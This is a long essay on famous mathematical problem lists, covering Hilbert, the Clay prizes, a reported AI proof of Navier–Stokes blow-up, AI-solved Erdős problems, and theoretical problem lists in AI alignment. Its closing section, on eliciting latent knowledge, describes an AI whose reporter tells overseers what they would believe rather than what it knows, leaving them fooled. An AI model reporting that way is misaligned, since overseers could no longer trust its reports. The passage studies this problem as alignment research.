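Grattan-Guinness suspects that the glamour of Hilbert's selection "may have distorted priorities somewhat". He gives no example of work that mathematicians neglected as a result. If he is right, the list must have influenced what people chose to study.

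### Vague and exact problems

The Clay Institute has to pose its problems precisely because it needs to know who has earned a million dollars. Some of Hilbert's problems were vague, and Gray values the room for interpretation they left mathematicians. Scientific American's *Hilbert Walked so the Clay Mathematics Institute Could Run* points out that untidy problems sometimes led people to work out what the right questions were. The London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' *23 Mathematical Challenges* (2021), a list modelled on Hilbert's, deliberately mixes exact and loosely posed problems. Its compilers found that the exact ones tend to come from established fields and the loosely posed ones from emerging fields.

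A vague problem is most useful when somebody later makes it exact, as Grad did with part of the sixth. Smale did something similar with the second half of Hilbert's sixteenth problem. It concerns equations of the form

d*x*/d*t* = *P*(*x*, *y*), d*y*/d*t* = *Q*(*x*, *y*),

where *P* and *Q* are polynomials of degree at most *d*. A limit cycle is an isolated closed loop among the solutions. Hilbert asked for the greatest possible number of limit cycles and their positions, and Smale asked whether the number is always at most *d*^*q* for some fixed *q*.

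An exact question was not enough to bring success here, and Smale wrote that progress on the problem "seems to be backwards". Henri Dulac claimed in 1923 that the number is always finite. In 1957 Ivan Petrovskii and Evgenii Landis claimed specific bounds, but other mathematicians found a gap in their proof, and Shi Songling found a counterexample to their bound for *d* = 2. Yulij Ilyashenko then found an error in Dulac's argument. By 1992 he and Jean Écalle had each published a long new proof that the number is finite, but they gave no bound.

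### Prize money

The Wolfskehl prize attracted mostly wrong proofs, and the Clay prizes provide little evidence that money helps. Grigori Perelman, the only winner so far, had begun studying Ricci flow before the institute announced its prizes, and he refused the money.

The economists Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas studied the effects of prizes in competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held between 1839 and 1939. They reported in 2012 that prizes attracted more entries and improved the quality of patents, and that medals mattered more than money. The effect on patents was especially clear when the society chose prize categories by a fixed rotation. The rotation matters because a society that chooses already popular fields may take credit for progress that would have happened anyway. The Clay list presents the same difficulty.

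Ching Jin, Yifang Ma and Brian Uzzi compared scientific topics associated with a prize to similar topics without one. They reported in 2021 that the prizewinning topics produced 40 per cent more papers in the five to ten years after the award. But the prizes they studied rewarded finished work, and the agricultural prizes were for practical inventions, so neither study measures the effect of offering a million dollars for a proof.

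AI companies now have their own reasons to work on listed problems. The Clay Institute's million-dollar prize is a small sum for them, but solving a famous problem is good publicity for a model. International Business Times notes that Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the week Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq.

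## Navier-Stokes and the wording of a prize problem

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time under the standard equations of fluid motion. In the Clay Institute's official description, *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (2022), Charles Fefferman of Princeton asks for a proof of any one of four exact statements. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a proof of two of them. In that proof an outside force drives the fluid, so it left open whether a fluid can reach infinite speed without one.

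### The equations

Let *u* be the fluid's velocity and *p* its pressure at each point and time. For a fluid of constant density, the equations are

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*Δ*u* + *f*,
∇·*u* = 0.

The first equation is Newton's law, force equals mass times acceleration, for a small parcel of fluid. The left side is the parcel's acceleration. The term ∂*u*/∂*t* is the rate at which velocity changes at a fixed point, and (*u*·∇)*u* is the rate at which the parcel's velocity changes because it is moving to a place where the velocity is different. For example, water speeds up as it enters a narrow section of pipe, even if the velocity at every fixed point stays the same.

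On the right side, −∇*p* represents the push on fluid from high pressure to low. The term *ν*Δ*u* represents the effect of viscosity, the friction between neighbouring parcels, which evens out differences in velocity. The term *f* represents any outside force, such as gravity or stirring. The second equation means the fluid is incompressible, so as much flows into any region as flows out.

The difficulty comes from the term (*u*·∇)*u*, which contains the velocity twice. Doubling the velocity everywhere doubles the viscous term but quadruples this one, so viscosity might be too weak to keep a fast flow smooth.

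Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions always exist in a weak sense, meaning that they satisfy the equations on average but may not be smooth. A smooth solution exists for at least a short time, and forever if the initial velocity is small enough. In two dimensions flows always stay smooth, but Fefferman warns that this "gives no hint" about three dimensions, because the main difficulties are absent in two. In three dimensions a vortex can spin faster when the flow stretches it along its axis, which cannot happen in a two-dimensional flow. Luis Caffarelli, Robert Kohn and Louis Nirenberg later proved that any singularities must be so rare that the speed cannot remain infinite at a point, even a moving one, for any length of time.

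### Fefferman's four alternatives

| | Fluid fills all of space | Flow repeats periodically in space |
|---|---|---|
| With no outside force, every smooth initial velocity leads to a flow that stays smooth for ever | A | B |
| For some smooth initial velocity and some smooth outside force, no flow stays smooth for ever | C | D |

Here "smooth" means derivatives of every order exist. In A and C, the initial velocity and the force must also fall off quickly at large distances, and the fluid's energy must stay bounded. These conditions rule out trivial breakdowns caused by something infinitely far away.

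Fefferman offered four alternatives to give "reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem". Someone trying to prove smoothness can assume there are no outside forces, while someone trying to prove breakdown can use them.

As a result, A and C are not opposites. The opposite of A is that some flow breaks down without any force. That would also prove C, since one can take *f* = 0, but a proof of C does not refute A. Logically, one mathematician could have proved smoothness (A) and another breakdown (C), and both would have answered the official question correctly.

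### OpenAI's result

OpenAI proved C, and its construction also gives D. According to the theorem in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, for every positive viscosity there is a smooth force, acting only in a bounded region and for a limited time, that drives a fluid initially at rest to speeds that grow without limit as *t* approaches 1, while the fluid's kinetic energy stays bounded.

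OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how an unreleased AI model found the proof. On 1 September OpenAI heard rumours that two prize problems had been solved, and set agents to work on all the open ones. Some groups of agents tried to prove that fluids stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they can break down. OpenAI also gave the agents easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, in which *ν* is 0. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to find a blow-up for these equations with no outside force.

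OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. A group of about 10,000 agents found the Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. Writing and checking a Lean version took another 17 hours. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", which is more than the prize is worth. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

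The rumours concerned Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who released a blow-up result for the Euler equations with a smooth force hours before OpenAI's announcement. According to Hindustan Times, Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on their work, including drafts they had kept in its coding tool Codex. OpenAI acknowledged that the pair had the Euler result first but denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of it before publication. It later said an internal investigation had confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts "could not have influenced the system in any way".

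### How the driven fluid blows up

It is easy to find a force that makes a fluid blow up if the force itself may become infinite. One can choose any incompressible flow, put it into the equations and define *f* as whatever makes the two sides equal. It is hard to choose a flow that blows up while *f* remains smooth.

A simpler equation, *y*′ = *y*² + *f*, shows what this requires. If we choose *y* = 2/(1 − *t*), then *f* must be −2/(1 − *t*)², which becomes infinite at *t* = 1. If we choose *y* = 1/(1 − *t*), then *y*′ and *y*² both become infinite but cancel exactly, so *f* is 0. In OpenAI's proof, terms of the Navier–Stokes equations cancel in a similar way. They do not have to cancel exactly, but what remains must be smooth.

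The flow is a vortex that contracts towards a single point. Fluid spirals inwards and speeds up, much as a skater spins faster by pulling in their arms, and then escapes upwards and downwards along the axis. If *τ* is the time left before the blow-up, the sizes are roughly

radius ~ *τ*^(1/2), height ~ *τ*^(1/2 − *h*), speed ~ *τ*^(−1/2 − *h*),

where *h* is a fixed positive number below 1/100. Each time *τ* falls by a factor of 100, the core becomes 10 times narrower and its speed rises slightly more than tenfold. The core's energy is proportional to its volume times the square of its speed, which gives *τ*^(1/2 − 3*h*). This goes to 0, so the speed can become infinite without infinite energy. Viscosity does not become negligible. It slows the inward flow at every stage, but not enough to stop the vortex from spinning up.

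This vortex has to join a calmer flow outside it, and keeping the ring-shaped region between them in balance would take an infinite force. OpenAI's proof adds pulses, which are rapid ripples in this region, to take the place of that force. Suppose a ripple moves some fluid outwards with a surplus of spin and an equal amount inwards with a matching deficit. The average change in velocity is zero, but both movements carry spin outwards. Many such pulses, arranged on finer and finer scales, cancel the infinite part of the force. The outside force only has to start each pulse with a tiny push, because the pulse then grows by taking energy from the vortex.

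The Lean check is good evidence for the proof, although Peter Woit of Columbia University questioned in October whether people could trust it. Mathematicians have also begun to explain the argument in ordinary prose. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026) completes a two-part account meant to make the proof readable. Lei and Ren claim no original contribution, but their account gives specialists an argument they can examine for themselves.

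### Whether the force is a loophole

On 11 September the Clay Institute said in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its process for judging solutions was "deliberately unhurried". Ten days later, Scientific American asked in a headline whether OpenAI had solved the wrong Navier–Stokes problem. The objection is that the outside force is a loophole. The reply is that Fefferman's official problem description, which the prize rules require a solution to answer, explicitly allows a force.

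The reply is correct about the prize. But people often described the problem without mentioning a force. *Instantaneous Type I blow-up and non-uniqueness of smooth solutions* (2025) presents the question as whether the solution "from some initial data" can become singular. Howlett's *Humans and AI race to ‘blow up’ math’s toughest equations* (June 2026) compares a blow-up to a tiny tornado suddenly appearing in a cup of coffee. Someone with this picture in mind would want to know what a fluid does when left alone, and OpenAI's theorem does not answer that.

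A force can keep adjusting the flow until the moment of blow-up, whereas an initial velocity acts only once. This difference matters more than how the force was chosen. One could object that the force is artificial because OpenAI's proof chooses the flow first and then works out the force that produces it, but a blow-up without force would probably also need a very carefully chosen initial velocity.

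Even with a smooth force, blow-up is hard to produce. In two dimensions it is impossible. In three dimensions, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years developing an approach to blow-up with an outside force, in which they repeatedly added small ripples to a flow and the larger motion amplified them. Tao (2026) explains that earlier work of this kind on similar equations needed forces that were not fully smooth, and he called Buckmaster and Alpöge's extension to smooth forces "a remarkable achievement".

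The blow-up also doesn't depend on one exceptional force. In *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, Cao, Chi and Nie (2026) clear a small region inside another flow and place a shrunken copy of OpenAI's solution there, where the two do not interact. They show that, for a fluid starting at rest, every smooth force has others arbitrarily close to it that cause a blow-up. Closeness is measured here in a way that gives limited weight to fine detail, and the result fails under stricter measures. It therefore doesn't imply that ordinary stirring is likely to cause a blow-up.

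The word "smooth" may matter as much as the permission to use a force. Lei and Ren's account, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026), cites a September preprint on the regularity of certain nearly symmetric flows when the force is analytic. Analyticity is a stricter condition than smoothness. An analytic force that is zero throughout some region must be zero everywhere, so OpenAI's force, which acts only in a bounded region, is not analytic. If Fefferman had required analytic forces, OpenAI's theorem would not have met his conditions.

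The theorem was also useful for A, the question it left open. Any proposed proof of A that would still work with a smooth force added must be wrong, because it would contradict C. Many standard estimates still hold with a smooth force, so the theorem rules out a class of proofs, as Tao's averaged equation does.

### The claim without a force

On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper that claims a blow-up with *f* = 0. If it is correct, A is false, and the answer no longer depends on whether one allows a force.

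Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the strategy follows one of the expected routes. It begins by computing a flow that approximately repeats itself on smaller and smaller scales. For example, if each stage is half as wide and twice as fast as the one before, it takes a quarter as long, so infinitely many stages fit into a finite time, as in Tao's averaged equation. Because the computed flow satisfies the equations only approximately, the proof must also show that an exact solution lies nearby. This requires a guaranteed limit on the error, as in Tucker's work on the Lorenz attractor.

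Buckmaster and Alpöge's paper promises a file of numerical data that others need to check a key step, but they did not release it. They released a Lean version, but a full check was not possible without the file. As of 22 November, nobody outside the team had checked the result, according to Hindustan Times. Tao thought the paper needed more work to become a properly written proof.

Unlike Navier-Stokes, the Euler equations are not on the Clay list, though Fefferman called them "very important". OpenAI's September result for Euler already used no outside force. In November, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu released a readable proof of a blow-up without outside force, along with a Lean version. Nobody needed prize rules to see that the unforced result was more interesting.

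### What the problem was for

The goal was always broader than a yes or no answer. The Clay Mathematics Institute's original public page, *Navier-Stokes Equations*, described the challenge as making "substantial progress toward a mathematical theory" that would unlock the secrets of the equations. Fefferman ended his description of the problem by saying that our understanding was primitive, since we did not even know whether smooth solutions exist, and that a solution would probably need "some deep, new ideas".

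Woit made this point more generally in *Slopocalypse*, a blog post about the results OpenAI released in October. He wrote that mathematicians earn credit for solving problems, which is only a proxy for new understanding. For Navier–Stokes, the proxy was probably a good one while only people worked on the problem, because they would have had to understand a great deal about fluids to solve it. OpenAI's agents produced a proof before any person understood it. Its ideas may still turn out to be deep, but meeting Fefferman's conditions does not establish that, so specialists have to study the proof to find out.

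Fefferman could easily have prevented the dispute over forces by requiring *f* to be zero in C and D, as he did in A and B. He could not have required understanding in the same way, because experts can agree much more easily on whether a proof establishes an exact statement than on whether it explains how fluids behave.

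## Erdős's problems and solutions produced by machines

Paul Erdős (1913–1996) was a Hungarian mathematician who lived out of a suitcase, stayed with colleagues and posed problems wherever he went. Most of his problems are small and exact. He scattered them through more than 1,000 papers and many letters, and often offered his own money for a solution, from $10 to several thousand dollars depending on how hard or important he thought the problem was. Hilbert and the Clay Institute each selected a few problems for a purpose, but Erdős never drew up a final list.

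Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began compiling a list of Erdős's problems in 2023 and put it on a public website. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that he hoped modern techniques would resolve the obscure problems and leave a core of difficult ones. When Erdős had stated a problem unclearly, Bloom worked out the most sensible version. By September 2026 the site listed 1,217 problems, of which 652 were open.

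### A fertile problem and a forgotten one

In 1936 Erdős and Paul Turán considered sets of whole numbers that don't contain *k* evenly spaced members. For example, {1, 2, 4, 8, 9} has no three evenly spaced members, and no larger subset of the numbers from 1 to 9 has this property. Erdős and Turán conjectured that, for any fixed *k*, the share of the numbers up to *N* that such a set can contain approaches zero as *N* grows. Endre Szemerédi proved this in 1975, and Erdős paid him $1,000.

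The proof led to Szemerédi's regularity lemma, which states roughly that one can divide any large network into a limited number of parts so that the links between most pairs of parts look random. Hillel Furstenberg and Timothy Gowers later found very different proofs, each of which opened a new line of research. Ben Green and Terence Tao relied on Szemerédi's theorem in their 2004 proof about evenly spaced primes.

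Problem 333 on Bloom's site, about sums of sets of integers, had no such influence. Erdős himself had resolved it in a 1977 paper, but the site still listed it as open in December 2025.

### Old solutions and new ones

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model had only found existing solutions, and Weil's post has since been deleted. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price made the same mistake that Christmas. Barreto announced an AI solution to Problem 333 in the morning, and within hours another user pointed out a 1977 paper that had already solved it. Finding lost solutions helps maintain a problem list, but it is evidence of skill at searching rather than at solving open problems.

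On 4 January 2026 Barreto and Price got a solution to Problem 728, which concerns divisibility, from GPT-5.2 Pro. This time nobody could find an earlier solution. The pair had learned that the model made little progress if they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they made the problem sound easier than it was. Price, who could not verify the mathematics himself, would give each solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeat this until the result looked sound.

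A team led by Google DeepMind worked through 700 problems that month, solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. A second DeepMind team reported in May that its system had solved 9 of 353 for a few hundred dollars per problem.

### The unit-distance problem

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced a much more important result. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. In a large square grid with spacing 1, each point has four neighbours at that distance, which gives about 2*n* pairs. A finer grid does better. If the spacing is 1/√65, two points are 1 apart when the squares of their horizontal and vertical separations, counted in grid steps, add up to 65. Because

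65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7²,

each point now has 16 partners, so there are about 8*n* pairs. By choosing numbers that are sums of two squares in many ways, Erdős obtained at least *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs for some positive constant *c*. He conjectured that no arrangement does better, except perhaps by having a larger *c*.

Mathematicians generally believed him, but an unreleased OpenAI model found better arrangements. It used algebraic number theory, the study of number systems like those Kummer investigated. The grid already uses a little of this subject, since 1² + 8² = (1 + 8*i*)(1 − 8*i*), but nobody had successfully applied the subject's deeper tools to the problem. Nine mathematicians assessed and streamlined the proof in a companion paper, where Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the result to a leading journal "without any hesitation".

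### Sixty-eight problems on a fixed budget

AI companies seldom report how many problems they tried or what the attempts cost. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore asked Bloom to choose difficult and interesting open Erdős problems, and gave five AI models the same 68 problems. Each model had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a complete proof or disproof in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four models solved none.

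Epoch AI then raised its total to five by making further attempts with Astra and larger budgets. All three additional solutions cost more than $300, so the limit had kept the score down. One of them disproved the conjecture that Bloom lists first, which concerns sets such as {3, 5, 6, 7}, in which no two different selections have the same sum. Erdős had conjectured that the largest member of such a set with *n* members is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Most of the problems remained unsolved even with the larger budgets. Epoch AI made 172 attempts at these unsolved problems and spent over $220,000 across all attempts, including the successful ones.

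Requiring Lean makes the test harder than finding a proof. OpenAI's unit-distance argument took 18 pages in ordinary prose, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. The paper cited a deep theorem that Lean's library lacked, so the Lean version had to include a proof of it.

### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI published a large batch of results from an unreleased model. Reported totals differ because some count manuscripts and others count problems. Woit's *Slopocalypse* gives 722 papers, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer counted 372 problems, so there were about two manuscripts per problem. The "over 350 findings" in a summary of Bumiller's *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'* fits the problem count. Understanding AI's figure of 706 results is close to the manuscript count and probably isn't a count of separate discoveries.

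By 10 October, about 156 of the 372 results in the release (42 per cent) had a complete Lean proof. People still had to check the others by reading them, so it is safer to call the 372 results claimed solutions than solved problems.

| Date in 2026 | System | Problems tried | New solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Google DeepMind | 700 | 4 |
| May | Google DeepMind | 353 | 9 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, $300 per problem | 68 | 2 |
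| October | OpenAI's unreleased model | about 4,000 | 372 claimed |

The rows are not directly comparable, because Bloom picked the 68 problems for their difficulty and OpenAI's 4,000 came from many fields. Progress on Bloom's problems is a better measure of the change. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, and many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release.

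### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, 25 Fields Medalists published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argued that famous problems have served as landmarks. According to the translation in Digi24's *Cei mai mari 25 de matematicieni ai lumii avertizează asupra amenințării AI*, a solution used to be a clear sign of new ideas and methods, which other mathematicians then studied and simplified over years of talks and discussion. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* quotes the central claim, that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. If a machine supplies a solution without the understanding, solving a problem is no longer evidence of what mathematicians wanted from it.

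Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* reports that one of the signatories, Hugo Duminil-Copin, compared this to being airdropped on the summit of Mount Everest instead of climbing it. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, gives a more concrete example of what people learn by working on a problem themselves. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began with the gaps between cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have gaps of 7, 19, 37 and 61, which have gaps of 12, 18 and 24, and the next gaps are both 6. He found that *n*th powers always lead to the constant *n*!. This helped him understand the subject when he was taught it later, though it did not prove Fermat's theorem.

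Gowers nevertheless declined to sign. He thinks some mathematicians want understanding in order to solve problems, while others solve problems in order to understand. He did not want to tell the first group, which includes him, that their priorities are wrong.

### Thurston and the emptying of foliation theory

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than how they prove theorems. He drew part of his answer from his early work on foliations, which are ways of filling a space with layers that fit together like the pages of a book.

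In the 1970s Thurston proved several major theorems about which spaces have foliations. One is that a closed space can be filled smoothly with layers one dimension lower exactly when its Euler characteristic is zero. For a surface divided into polygons, the Euler characteristic is the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces. For a cube this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Any such division of a sphere also gives 2, so a sphere has no foliation by curves. A doughnut surface has Euler characteristic 0 and can be filled with parallel circles.

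Within a couple of years, people were advising students not to go into foliations because Thurston was clearing out the field. He thought interesting questions remained. He blamed the way he had written his proofs, which were hard to follow for anyone without his background, and his belief that other mathematicians mainly wanted answers. They also wanted to understand the subject themselves and to prove theorems of their own. When he turned to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining his way of thinking and left results for others to prove, and that field grew.

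Thurston's story supports the medallists' warning, and it also shows that one person can cause others to leave a field without a machine. But it is one mathematician's recollection of one field, and people leaving did not make his theorems worthless. His remedy was better explanation, which is also possible for proofs found by machines.

### Hilbert's twenty-fourth problem

Hilbert considered ending his Paris list with a problem about proofs, but left it out. The historian Rüdiger Thiele found it in one of Hilbert's notebooks and published it in *Hilbert's Twenty-Fourth Problem* (2003). Hilbert wanted criteria for the simplicity of proofs, and a way to show that a proof is the simplest possible. He thought that under given conditions there could be only one simplest proof. If a theorem has two proofs, he wrote, mathematicians should keep working until they can derive each from the other or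 see exactly which different assumptions the two proofs use.

If "simplest" means "shortest", then in a fixed formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a program could find a simplest proof of any theorem with a known proof by checking every text shorter than that proof. This would take far too long in practice, and the result might be unreadable. Length also depends on what one may cite, as the 18-page and 1.2-million-line versions of the unit-distance proof show. In Anthropic's rewriting of the Riemann proof, the readable version was about four times as long as the shortest one, so short and clear can be different aims. Nobody has found a criterion that captures what Hilbert wanted. But his problem implies that a theorem can deserve further work after someone has proved it. Erdős thought so too, and liked to imagine a book in which God keeps the best proof of every theorem.

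### The case for machine-made proofs

Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that mathematicians have always used theorems they have not fully digested. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He sees computer-checked machine proofs as a new tool, and thinks that deciding which ones to study may help mathematicians see what is worth understanding. His argument is convincing for a theorem that others can apply, such as the Riemann hypothesis, but weaker for an isolated Erdős problem, whose solution may have no further use.

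In the same article, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that mathematics is about understanding but points out that universities have long rewarded people for publishing papers. He thinks the medallists should have used their declaration to call for changes to those rewards.

The unit-distance proof is the best evidence of 2026 that a machine's solution can give people new ideas. Mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. Bloom and three others then used related techniques to disprove the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. The conjecture states that a set of *n* numbers always produces nearly *n*² different sums or nearly *n*² different products. For example, the numbers 1, 2, 3, …, *n* have only 2*n* − 1 different sums but many products, while the powers of 2 have few products but many sums. Bloom and his colleagues constructed sets for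 which both counts grow more slowly than the conjecture predicts.

But experts had read the unit-distance proof closely. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that nobody has read or will read. Some leading mathematicians don't want to read such work at all. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, says in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* that he generally avoids AI-generated text. OpenAI's October release was therefore a much harder test of the argument for later simplification than a single famous result, because the same few specialists are needed to read 722 manuscripts.

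The kind of departure Thurston described may also be happening with Erdős problems. Noga Alon of Princeton, who estimates that he has solved a few dozen of them, has stopped trying because he sees no point now that AI can solve them. By contrast, Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and never finished his master's degree in mathematics, takes ideas from AI models, simplifies and generalises them, and says his final proofs are easier to read than the ones he started from. He also has more collaborators than before, including people who write to him with ideas to work on together.

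## Theoretical problem lists in AI alignment

AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, is not a precisely stated problem, so theorists have tried to extract precise problems from it, as Harold Grad did with part of Hilbert's sixth problem.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, was among the first to try listing open problems in AI alignment. The *Open Problems* index on LessWrong, a forum where MIRI researchers discussed their work, includes a June 2012 proposal for a series called "Open Problems in Friendly AI", and papers in the series followed in 2013. In 2014 Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote a research agenda for the field now known as agent foundations. They looked for things nobody would know how to program even on a computer with unlimited speed, such as an agent that reasons well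 about a world it is part of.

### The Löbian obstacle

An AI system that writes software might write an improved version of itself, which then writes another, and so on. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes this as an agent tiling itself, and raises the question of how the original agent can trust that later ones will keep similar goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this question in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), the second paper in its series. According to the paper, Paul Christiano helped refine the work at a workshop in November 2012.

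In the simplest model, an agent and its successor both use a system of axioms *T*, and each takes an action only after proving in *T* that the action is safe. The successor is supposed to find actions that the first agent has not thought of, so the first agent can't check them all in advance and needs a general argument. The argument is that the successor will take an action *b* only if *T* proves that *b* is safe, so *b* will be safe. This relies on the principle that if *T* proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe.

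Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if *T* proves "if *A* is provable in *T*, then *A*", then *T* proves *A*. The first agent can therefore establish the principle for *b* only if it can prove directly that *b* is safe. Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If *T* proves "if *A* is provable in *T*, then *A*", then adding the negation of *A* to *T* as an axiom gives a system that proves that *T* does not prove *A*. This is equivalent to proving the new system's own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. The negation of *A* therefore contradicts *T*, so *T* proves *A*.

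The successor could use weaker axioms, since a strong system can often prove that a weaker one is reliable. But then each generation would have to reason with weaker axioms than the one before.

The Löbian obstacle depends on modelling trust as proof. As Demski, Hsia and Rapoport note in *Understanding Trust* (2025), Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason with probabilities, although he did not show that such agents would keep their goals. They sketch basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. How to trust a successor is still a real question, but the obstacle was partly a product of the model.

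Work on the obstacle also led to a result about the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Mihaly Barasz and colleagues, including Christiano, Herreshoff and Yudkowsky, considered programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will. If "both cooperate" were provable, each program would find the proof it needs and cooperate. The programs can prove this conditional statement from their axioms, so by Löb's theorem they can also prove that both cooperate, and therefore both cooperate.

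### Logical induction

An agent that does not rely on proof alone needs probabilities for mathematical statements, and standard probability theory does not provide useful ones. A theorem is true in every possible case, so Kolmogorov's axioms give it probability 1 even if nobody has found a proof. But a reasoner with limited time might give probability 1/10 to the statement that the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π is 7. MIRI called this kind of ignorance logical uncertainty.

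In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed a criterion for handling logical uncertainty well. It applies to a market in which a contract on a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so the contract's price serves as a probability. Each day a theorem prover announces more theorems, and the market sets new prices. A trader is a program that decides in polynomial time what to buy and sell. The market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

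Suppose the market kept offering contracts, at 5 cents each, on whether particular digits of π are 7. If about a tenth of those digits are 7, as everyone expects, a trader who bought every contract would gain an average of 5 cents per contract, and the total profit could grow without limit. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, unless some efficient program can predict the digits better. Similarly, if an efficient program prints an endless list of theorems, the market's price for the *n*th theorem on day *n* approaches $1, even if the proofs take much longer to find.

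Garrabrant and his colleagues also showed how to construct such a market. Each day they combine many traders into one, limiting how much each can lose. A fixed-point theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer, Hilbert's old critic, guarantees that prices exist at which the combined trader cannot profit, whatever the truth turns out to be.

Finding these prices takes far too long to be practical, which is awkward for a problem that exists only because computing time is limited. The guarantees also concern the long run, so a trader could make a billion dollars before the market learned from its mistakes. The work solved the conceptual part of the problem by describing what good reasoning under logical uncertainty could mean, but left out what a working system would need.

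Outside opinion of MIRI's research was mixed. In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 but expressed strong reservations about the research. A year later it gave $3.75 million, partly because a machine-learning researcher had reviewed the logical induction paper very favourably.

MIRI moved away from agent foundations in stages. In 2018 it announced that it was putting much of its effort into newer research, most of which it would not publish. Soares wrote in 2020 that this work had largely failed, meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. In January 2024 MIRI said that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe, and gave priority to policy and public communication. It did not conclude that the theorems were wrong or the questions unimportant. Its agent foundations team left later that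 year.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. That December, he, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published a report on a problem they called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system predicts what the security camera will show, and people approve a plan if the predicted video shows the diamond in place. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system might predict the theft correctly, since it has to account for the picture to predict the video, but people who see only the predicted video would be fooled. The problem is to train a "reporter" that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" according to what the system knows.

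The obvious method is to train the reporter on cases where people can check the answers. This would reward a reporter that translates the system's knowledge honestly, but it would equally reward one that works out what a person watching the video would believe, because people believe the truth in the training cases. The two reporters give different answers only when something fools people, and those are the cases where an honest reporter is needed.

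ARC treated any such story as a refutation. One researcher proposes a training method, another describes a possible world in which it fails, and the first must improve the method. For example, the first might propose favouring the simpler of the two reporters. This fails if the system thinks in concepts so unlike ours that translating them is more complicated than imitating a person. The counterexample need not be likely, because ARC wanted a method that would work however future AI systems turned out to think.

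ARC then offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for new proposals. By early 2022 it had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. None of the proposals solved the problem. Unlike the Wolfskehl and Clay prizes, ARC's prizes rewarded partial progress, such as an idea that handled the known counterexamples and could only be refuted with a new one.

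ELK kept the hard part of alignment that interested its authors, but it was not precisely stated, because nobody could define what an AI system "knows". *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) says ELK made sense philosophically but reports trouble turning it into experiments on current models.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

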